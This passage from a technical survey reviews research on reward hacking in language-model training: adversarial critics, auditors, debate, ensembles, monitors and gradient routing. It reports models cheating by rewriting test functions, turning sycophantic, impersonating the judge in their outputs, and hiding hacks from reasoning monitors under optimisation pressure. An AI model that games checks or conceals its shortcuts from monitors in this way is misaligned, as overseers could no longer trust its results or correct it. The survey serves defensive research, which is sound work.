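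Such experiments produce questions with measured answers. Karvonen and colleagues show a model its own earlier response, describe an edit to the prompt, and ask whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and "no" if it changed it by 15 or less. Leaving out the cases in between reduces errors due to chance.

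Two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, got much better at answering these questions, including for prompts from a different source. They predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same conversations. The training also carried over to planted hints. The smaller model at first answered "yes" every time it was asked whether a user's opinion had changed its verdict. After training, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model still answered "yes" too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference.

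The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same data about the smaller Qwen model, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. The models probably learned general patterns in how a particular model behaves, which another model could learn too.

The models were trained to write full explanations. These helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident claims about specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

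### Can a generator exploit the simulator?

In Counterfactual Simulation Training, a learned simulator reads the generator's text and predicts what the generator did. The reward depends on whether that prediction is correct, so persuasive reasoning that leads to a false prediction gets no reward. This makes the simulator harder to exploit than a critic, whose score directly determines the reward.

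The generator can still score well without explaining more. It can make its answers more predictable, as seems to have happened on two datasets. It can also include one accurate sentence about the cue and invent the rest of its reasoning, since the simulator needs only enough information to choose between two answers.

The rewriting step tries up to ten rewrites, which is a form of best-of-n selection, so an uninformative rewrite can also succeed by chance. If each uninformative rewrite had an independent 20% chance of producing a correct prediction, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). This risk matters less for planted cues, where the rewriter knows what to mention, than for general changes to a question. Testing the finished model with a different simulator would help reveal these accidental successes, and Karvonen and colleagues' results show that simulators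 can disagree about which explanations are useful.

When a developer knows which cue to remove, running the counterfactual is more reliable than asking the generator for an explanation, because the result doesn't depend on what the generator says about itself. But one extra run may not be enough. If a model chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, with or without the cue, two independent runs will disagree 48% of the time by chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). CHIVE therefore uses 30 responses per prompt for its test questions and 10 for its training data. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2 when Claude Opus runs it.

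Explanations of a model's behaviour are most valuable when nobody can test them with a clean edit to the prompt. For example, Karvonen and colleagues describe asking whether a model acted as it did because it suspected a test but didn't write this down. Tools that read a model's internal activity might help in such cases, but none of the three that the researchers tried improved Claude Opus's predictions, even for behaviour that could be checked by editing the prompt.

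## Does it help to keep training the critic on the generator's newest outputs?

Counterfactual training can fix only the flaws that its pairs happen to test. A generator trained against the critic can expose others, because it produces more of whatever the critic wrongly rewards. Developers can therefore use a generator to search for the critic's mistakes, by repeating three steps:

1. A generator trains against the current critic and finds outputs that score highly.
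2. Someone labels those outputs as good or bad.
3. The critic trains on the new labels.

The new examples reflect the generator's current behaviour, so little effort goes into mistakes it never makes. The hard part is labelling them, because the critic has just given these outputs high scores and the correct labels have to come from another source. Recent methods differ mainly in what they use instead of human labellers.

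### What fresh labels achieve

Gao and colleagues calculated how much repeated retraining should help. They extended their formula for reinforcement learning to k rounds, each covering an equal part of the total distance d from the starting generator:

gold score = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The last term appears because each round restarts on the steep early part of the curve. If a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 5, the gold score is 3.39 with one round, 4.78 with four and 6.16 with sixteen, so each fourfold increase in rounds adds the same amount. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. More rounds also can't recover losses already included in a, such as those from random noise in the critic's scores.

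Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a generator of 410 million parameters. In each round, a much larger gold model labelled new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The critics became more robust and the generators' gold scores rose, but for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, even though the gold model itself had supplied the labels.

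Restarting from the original generator in each round was reliable but threw away earlier progress. Generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation, even with a better critic.

Labelling in rounds can also be too slow. *CoRe* (2026) describes video generators exploiting the critic within only a few hundred updates, so its method continually refits the critic on the generator's current samples.

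### Using a second critic to label exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replace the human labeller with a second critic. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate language model, the attacker, to find responses that the target critic likes and the second critic does not:

attack reward = target critic's score − λ × second critic's score

This formula applies only if the target critic scores the response above its average for ordinary responses; otherwise, the attacker receives a large penalty. The researchers put both critics' scores on the same scale, with an average of 0, and tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

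Suppose λ is 10. A response that scores 1 with the target critic and −2 with the second gets a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. A response that scores 1 with both gets 1 − 10 = −9, so the reward does little to encourage good answers.

Adv-RM keeps only responses on which the critics disagree unusually strongly, and labels each one worse than an ordinary response to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues checked this labeling rule against a gold model. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but among the attacker's responses, greater disagreement usually meant lower quality (−0.70). The rule is therefore reasonable for extreme cases but not for ordinary ones.

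The attacker found flaws in three leading critics. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the critic. For one critic, annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks but an LLM judge with 405 billion parameters confirmed only 24%, so a developer relying on that judge would have missed most of them.

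Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 attacks to the original comparisons and trained a new critic from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attacker no longer succeeded. Generators trained against the new critic kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary critic. In the experiments with a gold model, the generators' best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that their quality began to decline later.

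The researchers also trained generators against an RRM critic, which learns from answers borrowed from other prompts. The RRM critic did well, but training was less stable than with Adv-RM. The two methods could be combined, since RRM adds off-topic answers to the critic's training data and Adv-RM adds answers found by a search.

Adv-RM takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding far more than 1,000 attacks made the generators worse, possibly because the attacks resemble each other and the critic overfits to them.

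A more basic weakness is that the attacker gets little reward for finding a mistake that both critics accept. In some experiments, the two critics were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. If the annotators had rewarded confidence in wrong answers, both critics would probably do so too, and the attacker would have no reason to search for such answers. An attacker that stops succeeding therefore shows only that it no longer finds mistakes on which the critics disagree.

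### Labelling by rule

A developer can also damage a response on purpose and require that its score doesn't rise. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use this rule for critics and for two kinds of search model:

penalty = max(0, score of damaged response − score of original)²

They apply the penalty to three kinds of damage: simple errors such as misspelled or repeated words, swaps of individual tokens, and unrelated sentences inserted into the text. The token swaps use HotFlip, which uses the critic's internal calculations to find replacements likely to raise the score. Another technique, projected gradient descent (PGD), makes small changes to the numbers that represent each token and trains the critic to give the right verdict despite them. HotFlip and PGD are closer to a search than to planned edits, because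 they target the critic's current weaknesses.

The researchers then attacked each critic by editing rejected responses, in up to 512 steps, to make them outscore the preferred ones. They also inserted unrelated sentences into preferred responses to see whether the score rose. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter critic. The researchers did not train any critic against the plausible word swaps, in which another language model suggests replacements that fit the context.

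| Critic's training | Simple errors | HotFlip swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

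The combined training gave the broadest protection, but plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time. They took 83 steps on average, up from 49. The researchers left paraphrasing out of the combination because it gave little protection against any of the attacks.

Generators trained against the combined critics also did somewhat better. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator against a combined critic and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare its responses with those of a generator trained against an ordinary critic. With a weak KL penalty, the combined-critic generator won 46.3% of comparisons and the other won 42.6%. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The generators trained against combined critics also stayed closer to their starting point. The gains are small and were judged by another model, and they don't show how long training could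 continue before quality fell.

### Checking the critic's objections

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the critic to name one likely error in an answer rather than score the whole answer. An external validator then checks whether the error is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. One objection is enough in principle because an answer is fully correct only if its weakest part is correct. As in debate, where models argue before a judge, one model has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

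The main experiment used short biographies, with facts checked against Wikipedia. The critic could try to win by inventing errors, so the validator first confirmed that the disputed claim appeared in the sentence the critic cited.

One biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud stated that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic wrongly flagged the claim that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the claim about the mosque, because the prayer had taken place in a church hall.

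The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter generator.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

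RLAC reached slightly higher accuracy than checking every fact, with less than a fifth as many checks. Its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts.

Wu and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter generator without a reliable validator or a critic that keeps learning. When they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell from 61.9% before training to 60.7% at the end.

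The share of correct facts rose to 82.5% with a frozen critic, slightly above the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning, so a developer who looked only at this share would have chosen the frozen critic. But the generator achieved the higher share partly by writing less. Its biographies had 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 incorrect ones, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 under the learning critic.

Late in training, the frozen critic also found errors hardly better than random picking would. About 81% of the facts it objected to were correct, compared with about 82% of all the facts in the final biographies. About 60% of the facts the learning critic objected to were correct.

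The validator rejects false objections, but it can't find errors that the critic misses. A biography with only such errors earns the full reward, so the generator can still exploit them. The critic has to keep learning in order to catch them.

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming, where the critic proposes a test that the generator's code might fail and the validator compares the code's output with a reference solution's. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator's score on HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, reached 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one. That gap is about two of the benchmark's 164 problems, so the fall in useful tests is better evidence than the final scores.

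A language model wrote the reference solutions, which were then filtered using existing tests, so even this validator could contain mistakes. It is unclear what, if anything, could serve as the validator for an essay or a poem.

### An auditor for a fixed critic

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the critic unchanged and trains a second network, the auditor, to recognise when the critic's scores are unreliable. The auditor uses the critic's internal activity to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. A generator called the hacker trains to earn high scores from the critic while evading the auditor, and the auditor trains on the hacker's outputs.

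The auditor needs examples of exploits, but not all of the hacker's high-scoring responses are bad. Beigi and colleagues select the suspicious ones with a formula:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the hacker's response outscores the response that annotators preferred, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same way the preferred response does. It compares the directions from the rejected response to each of the other two in the critic's internal representation, and is close to 1 if they point the same way.

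If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 4, then G is (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2. The suspicion is only 0.2 when C is 0.9, but 1.8 when C is 0.1, and in that case the response becomes an example of an exploit.

The auditor then stays fixed while an ordinary generator trains on an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = critic's score × (probability of being genuine)^γ

In a test on high-scoring responses, the critic barely separated good responses from exploits, giving them average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, these probabilities are squared, so the reward is multiplied by about 0.79 for good responses and 0.04 for exploits. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small positive number would raise it toward zero.

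The table compares methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and cheating on code includes writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training | Sycophancy | Response length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary critic | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
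| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Critic retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The last two rows use the same hacker, so most of the difference between them probably comes from how each method uses the hacker's responses. One round of retraining the critic removed some exploitation, but the auditor removed more. The generator's helpfulness score was 79.2 with the ordinary critic. The auditor kept it at 78.6, while retraining lowered it to 70.4.

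Exploits carried over between tasks. When a hacker was trained only to cheat on code, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Detection carried over less evenly. An auditor trained on sycophancy or on length recognised exploits of the other kind fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. AUC is the probability that the auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing gives 0.5. Transfer to or from code was weaker, with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62.

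The method can miss mistakes that came from the annotators. If they preferred confident answers, a confident wrong answer moves in the same direction as the preferred ones, so its suspicion score stays low. The method also needs access to the critic's internal activity. Because the auditor is fixed during the final training, a generator that trains long enough might learn to exploit it too.

### Comparing outputs with demonstrations

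Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoid the need to label exploits by using demonstrations, which are examples of the task done by people or by another model. Their method, VARL, trains a discriminator alongside the generator to tell demonstrations from the generator's outputs. As with generative adversarial networks, the labels are free. The generator's reward combines the discriminator with an ordinary check of the result:

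reward = result of the check (1 or 0) × discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration

One experiment used Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can pass by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. After imitating them and then training on the flawed check alone, a 3-billion-parameter generator cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, it cheated 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

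The cheating demonstrations did little harm because the discriminator compares how common a behaviour is in each source. An ideal discriminator gives this probability:

probability of being a demonstration = frequency among demonstrations / (frequency among demonstrations + frequency among the generator's outputs)

Suppose cheating occurs in 10% of the demonstrations and in 90% of the generator's passing outputs. A cheating output then gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, although both pass the check. If the generator also cheats only 10% of the time, both get 0.5 and cheating carries no penalty.

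The training record fits this account. Cheating rose briefly at about step 30 and then fell almost to zero, and the researchers suggest that the discriminator had learned to recognise it as typical of the generator. But the formula doesn't explain why the final rate was as low as 1%, because an ideal discriminator would favour cheating again once it became rarer in the generator's outputs than in the demonstrations.

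Multiplying the two parts of the reward also matters. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, a cheating output could still earn the full point for passing the test.

VARL also helped when the check was a learned critic. In a story-writing task, an LLM judge compared the generator's stories with human ones. When the generator was trained only on the judge's verdicts, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL kept the stories closer to the human range of styles, and they won almost as many comparisons under a different, stronger judge.

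However, a discriminator rewards outputs for resembling demonstrations, even if they are wrong. A worked solution that incorrectly adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 looks much like a good demonstration, so a discriminator that can't do the addition has no basis for rejecting it. VARL should therefore work best against exploits that look unusual once they become common.

### Why exploitation can return

A critic that trains only on the latest outputs can lose the ability to detect earlier exploits, and the generator can then return to them. Wolf and colleagues got by far the best results by keeping the comparisons from every round, although each round of training then takes more compute than the last. Beigi and colleagues store past exploits that the auditor still misses and mix them into its training. The rate of cheating on code was 18.4% with 1,000 stored examples and 25.0% with 250.

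Training two models against each other can also be unstable. In Damani and colleagues' story-writing task, a discriminator that read the full stories relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone made training steadier. In RLAC, accuracy first dipped from 65.3% to 64.1% because the untrained critic raised many poor objections.

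In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a critic on exploits they had already discovered, and the new critic still did not prevent reward hacking. This is the newest evidence against relying on retraining, and it fits the earlier results, in which retraining delayed or reduced exploitation without ending it. Wang and colleagues also warn in their survey that a generator and a critic that adapt to each other may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to see, and they argue that training still needs human preference data.

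Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, leaves the critic alone and changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the generator's recent responses, looks for bad habits that the critic seems to reward, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list:

reward = critic's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

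They tested it with a 35-billion-parameter generator on clinical counselling and story writing, using a separate benchmark for each.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, critic alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, critic alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the penalties, scores still fell slightly from their peak, but much less than with the critic alone. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

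Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it, so if the habit returns, the large model has to detect it again. It can find repeated openings and overused words by comparing a few dozen responses. Arithmetic errors that the critic accepts are harder to find this way, because they differ from problem to problem and detecting them requires redoing the calculation.

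## Which auxiliary checks reduce the problem, and which are learned around?

Developers who don't trust a critic can add another check, such as a second critic, an opponent that argues against each solution, or a monitor that looks for signs of cheating. How much a check helps depends largely on whether its results are used in training.

Suppose a critic accepts 100 wrong solutions from a generator, and a second check catches 90 of them. If the developer keeps this check out of training, training doesn't reward the generator for evading it, so the check can continue to expose the critic's mistakes. It may still become less effective if it shares those mistakes, as the separate judges did in Zhou's experiment. The check also only detects the problem, because the generator still learns from the critic alone.

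If the developer instead rewards only solutions that pass both checks, the 90 get no reward, but the 10 wrong solutions that pass both still get the full reward. Training makes solutions like those 10 more common, and the second check eventually catches few of the wrong ones. The developer can then no longer use that check to detect the problem, because most wrong solutions pass it.

| What the developer does with the verdict | Examples | What an exploit gains by evading the check |
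|---|---|---|
| Adds it to the reward | Questions to an evaluator, ensembles, debate, penalties | A higher reward |
| Removes flagged outputs from training | Screening | A chance to be reinforced |
| Uses it to decide which parameters learn | Gradient routing | No extra reward |
| Keeps it out of training | Answer keys, human readers, the reference panel in the rubric study | Nothing |

The last row is less secure than it looks, because a developer who tries many training recipes and keeps the one that scores best on a held-out check is also optimising against that check, though more slowly.

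### Asking an evaluator whether the answer is correct

Rentschler and Roberts train a generator on a language model's answers to general questions about each solution, a method they call meta-evaluation. The simplest question is whether the answer is correct. The evaluator sees the problem, the solution and the final answer, but no answer key:

reward = log(probability that the evaluator answers "yes")

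In the main experiment, a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters learned to solve GSM8K problems while acting as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as quickly as it did in training with the answer key. Some of that gain probably came from learning the required format for final answers, but the evaluator's judgements were still good enough to train on at first.

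When the researchers continued training well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. In one problem from this stage, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the correct answer is $3. The generator gave the answer as 12 before calculating anything, then wrote that the order already came to $18 and that 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Other solutions contained empty assurances that the answer had to be right, which the researchers think exploited the evaluator's tendency to agree.

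Stopping early would have avoided the collapse, but a developer needs problems with known answers to tell when to stop. The timing also depends on the evaluator. When two other small models, SmolLM3 and Gemma-3, were used as evaluators, accuracy began declining within a run of ordinary length.

### Why several critics can share a mistake

An obvious response is to use several critics, called an ensemble, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The blog post *Mitigations for Reward Hacking* gives two common ways to combine their scores cautiously:

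- uncertainty-weighted score = average score − λ × standard deviation of the scores
- worst-case score = lowest score from any critic

Both lower the reward when the critics disagree. The table shows how this works with two critics and invented scores.

| Answer | True quality | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong, repeats the question | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
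| Wrong, confident tone | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Only the first critic overrates the answer that repeats the question. Averaging the critics' scores ranks it below the correct answer, and the worst-case score removes the error entirely. Both critics give the confident answer the same inflated score, perhaps because the same annotators labelled their training data. Neither formula lowers that score, so training will favour the confident answer over the correct one.

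*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that cautious scoring with an ensemble of critics reduced overoptimisation in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the critics in an ensemble could make similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning.

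Rentschler and Roberts tried an ensemble of models from different developers, averaging the log-probabilities of "yes" from the generator itself and from frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The generator had found kinds of wrong solution that most of the evaluators accepted.

The ensemble averaged the logarithms of its evaluators' probabilities, which was already somewhat cautious. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.745, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of about 0.31. One very low probability therefore greatly reduces a solution's reward. The ensemble failed because too few evaluators gave very low probabilities to the solutions that the generator ended up writing.

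### Showing the evaluator a few correct answers

Giving the evaluator a small number of correct answers worked much better. For a random share of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt but never showed it to the generator. When they did this for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

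Known answers for 1% of problems are enough, even though a persuasive wrong answer still earns a high reward on the other 99%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor how the evaluator judges correctness. This is possible because the same model served as both evaluator and generator.

The reward formula could also explain this. Suppose persuasive writing raises the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on an ordinary problem. The reward rises by log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095, which adds up to 9.4 over 99 problems. On a hundredth problem, the evaluator can see that the answer is wrong and gives "yes" a probability of 0.0001, so the reward is about −9.2, which nearly cancels the gain from the other 99.

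This calculation depends on a logarithmic reward and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO would shrink the large loss to an ordinary size, so 1% might not be enough. The experiment also used one small model on school arithmetic, and the problems with known answers were the same kind as the rest. For essays or advice, a developer would need to give the evaluator some trusted information other than known answers.

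A related experiment rewarded solutions both for being correct and for being 200 to 500 characters long. The researchers gave the evaluator a measured character count, so the generator could not earn the length reward by persuading the evaluator. Solutions became almost half as long with no significant loss of accuracy.

### Leaking the answer and then changing it

A generator trained with a perfect answer key can still fail to learn to solve problems. Rentschler and Roberts showed this by adding the correct answer to each problem the generator saw in training. At test time, they replaced it with a random answer from another problem. A generator that solves the problem should be unaffected, because the problem itself stays the same.

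One test problem describes a program with 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer in its third month than in its second. The total is 60 + 180 + 126 = 366, but the prompt wrongly stated that the answer was 540. A generator trained on whether its answers were correct calculated 366 twice. It then changed the third month's downloads from 126 to 300, without giving a reason, and answered 540.

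Generators trained with the answer key had the same weakness. Copying the leaked answer had always earned them the maximum score, so neither kind of training favored doing the calculation.

The researchers then asked the evaluator a different question, whether the solution led logically from the problem to its answer, even if that answer didn't match the correct one. A generator trained this way answered more than 80% of the test problems correctly despite the false answers in the prompt. On the problem about downloads, it calculated 366 and kept that answer.

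This is good evidence that a check on reasoning can teach something that a check on answers misses. But a language model still gives the verdict, which serves as the reward. The researchers did not report whether this version also collapses under much longer training.

Such questions can also conflict with the original task. One reading-comprehension experiment combined exact answer matching with questions about whether the solution relied only on the supplied text. On a separate benchmark where the text contradicts common knowledge, accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for answer matching alone. Average accuracy on the training tasks fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because accuracy on one dataset that requires counting and arithmetic dropped from 50.7% to 24.2%. The evaluator may have treated calculated answers as unsupported by the text.

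### Training an opponent to criticise each solution

An evaluator might be harder to fool if another model pointed out the flaws in each solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve competition mathematics problems and to act as the critic in a debate about the solutions. The critic saw each solution and could either confirm it or argue against it. A weaker model, which the researchers kept fixed, then judged whether the final answer was correct.

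The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the opponent 0.25. Unlike RLAC, which used an external validator, this setup had no independent check on the opponent's objections.

| Training | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). Its larger benefit came later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the correct answers. Debate greatly delayed both declines. This delay matters most on tasks without answer keys, where a developer can't tell which version of the generator was best.

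Without debate, the solver learned to insert text posing as the judge or as another participant. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the solver did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

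Part of the stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver changed less at each step. Slower training doesn't explain the higher peak, but the comparison over equal numbers of steps probably overstates how well debate resists exploitation.

### What the opponent learns

The opponent can exploit the judge too. In early experiments, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a penalty for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers add limits of this kind. The drawback is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

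The opponent's instructions had little influence on what it learned. One version of the instructions told the opponent to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. The opponent often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received more reward when the solver lost. Some of its objections were about real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

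When the judge was weakened so that it could not reason at length, the opponent often invented errors or quotations and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy to nearly the level reached in ordinary debate with the stronger judge, although the replies became more aggressive.

The researchers also tried using the answer key to reward the opponent for leading the judge to the true verdict. The opponent made slow progress. But in a separate experiment it quickly learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so recognizing a wrong solution was evidently easier than convincing this judge.

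Debate worked only when the opponent trained along with the solver. Preliminary runs with a fixed opponent did no better than the judge alone. This agrees with RLAC, where a frozen critic's objections became less useful over time.

Debate doesn't always prevent exploitation. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate made the solver more accurate, but the opponent increasingly won through false criticisms. That study used easier problems, most of which the solver could answer before training. Both studies used mathematics, where a valid objection can settle the matter. A judge may find it harder to separate good arguments from persuasive ones when a question has no definite answer.

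### Penalising what a monitor catches

A monitor looks for signs of cheating instead of grading the whole output. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared a penalty, which lowers the reward of any response the monitor flags, with screening, which leaves flagged responses out of the update.

In coding experiments first reported in December 2025, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved programming problems but could also replace the function that tested its code. It tried this in 0.09% of responses before training, and cheated in about 79% after 200 training steps without a monitor.

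A perfect monitor almost eliminated the cheating. The rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results:

- **A probe**, which reads the model's internal activity, was right about 80% of the time. As a penalty, it kept cheating at 0% in every run.
- **A perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts reversed at random** was more accurate than the probe. As a penalty, it left an average cheating rate of 15%, because cheating took hold in one run.
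- **An LLM judge** was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. It still gave some protection as a penalty, but cheating took hold in two of three screening runs. Both uses reduced how much the model learned about programming.

A check's accuracy again did not reliably predict how well it would hold up in training. Penalties generally protected better than screening, probably because they discourage cheating, while screening only stops the model from learning from the cases it catches.

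A penalty also has to be large enough that cheating earns less than the average response. If cheating earns 1, the penalty is 1, and the monitor catches 90% of cases, cheating earns 0.1 on average. When the problems are so hard that the average response earns only 0.05, training still reinforces cheating. Raising the penalty to 2 lowers the average for cheating to 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. The larger penalty also applies to honest responses that the monitor flags by mistake, so it can slow real learning.

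This calculation assumes that all cheating is equally likely to be caught. If the monitor always misses one kind, that kind earns the full reward, however large the penalty. In the runs where cheating took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. Some of the model's responses had changed in ways that made cheating harder to recognise, but there were too few runs to show that this caused the drop.

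These results come from one small model on one kind of task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds environments for medical conversations and biography writing, which are closer to the work that learned critics usually grade.

### Training on the written reasoning

Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, because models often describe their shortcuts there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process had access to that reasoning and applied direct optimization pressure to it.

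Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions roughly track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning could have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

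In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change in the other run. Written reasoning is most useful as a check when it is not used to compute the reward.

### Confining what the model learns from cheating

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found a way to use a monitor during training without changing the reward. Their method, GRAFT, lets the generator learn to cheat but tries to store that learning where the developer can delete it:

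1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two equal sets of new parameters, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. The generator trains with both adapters switched on and earns the usual reward, even when it cheats.
3. If the monitor flags an output, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise it changes both.
4. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

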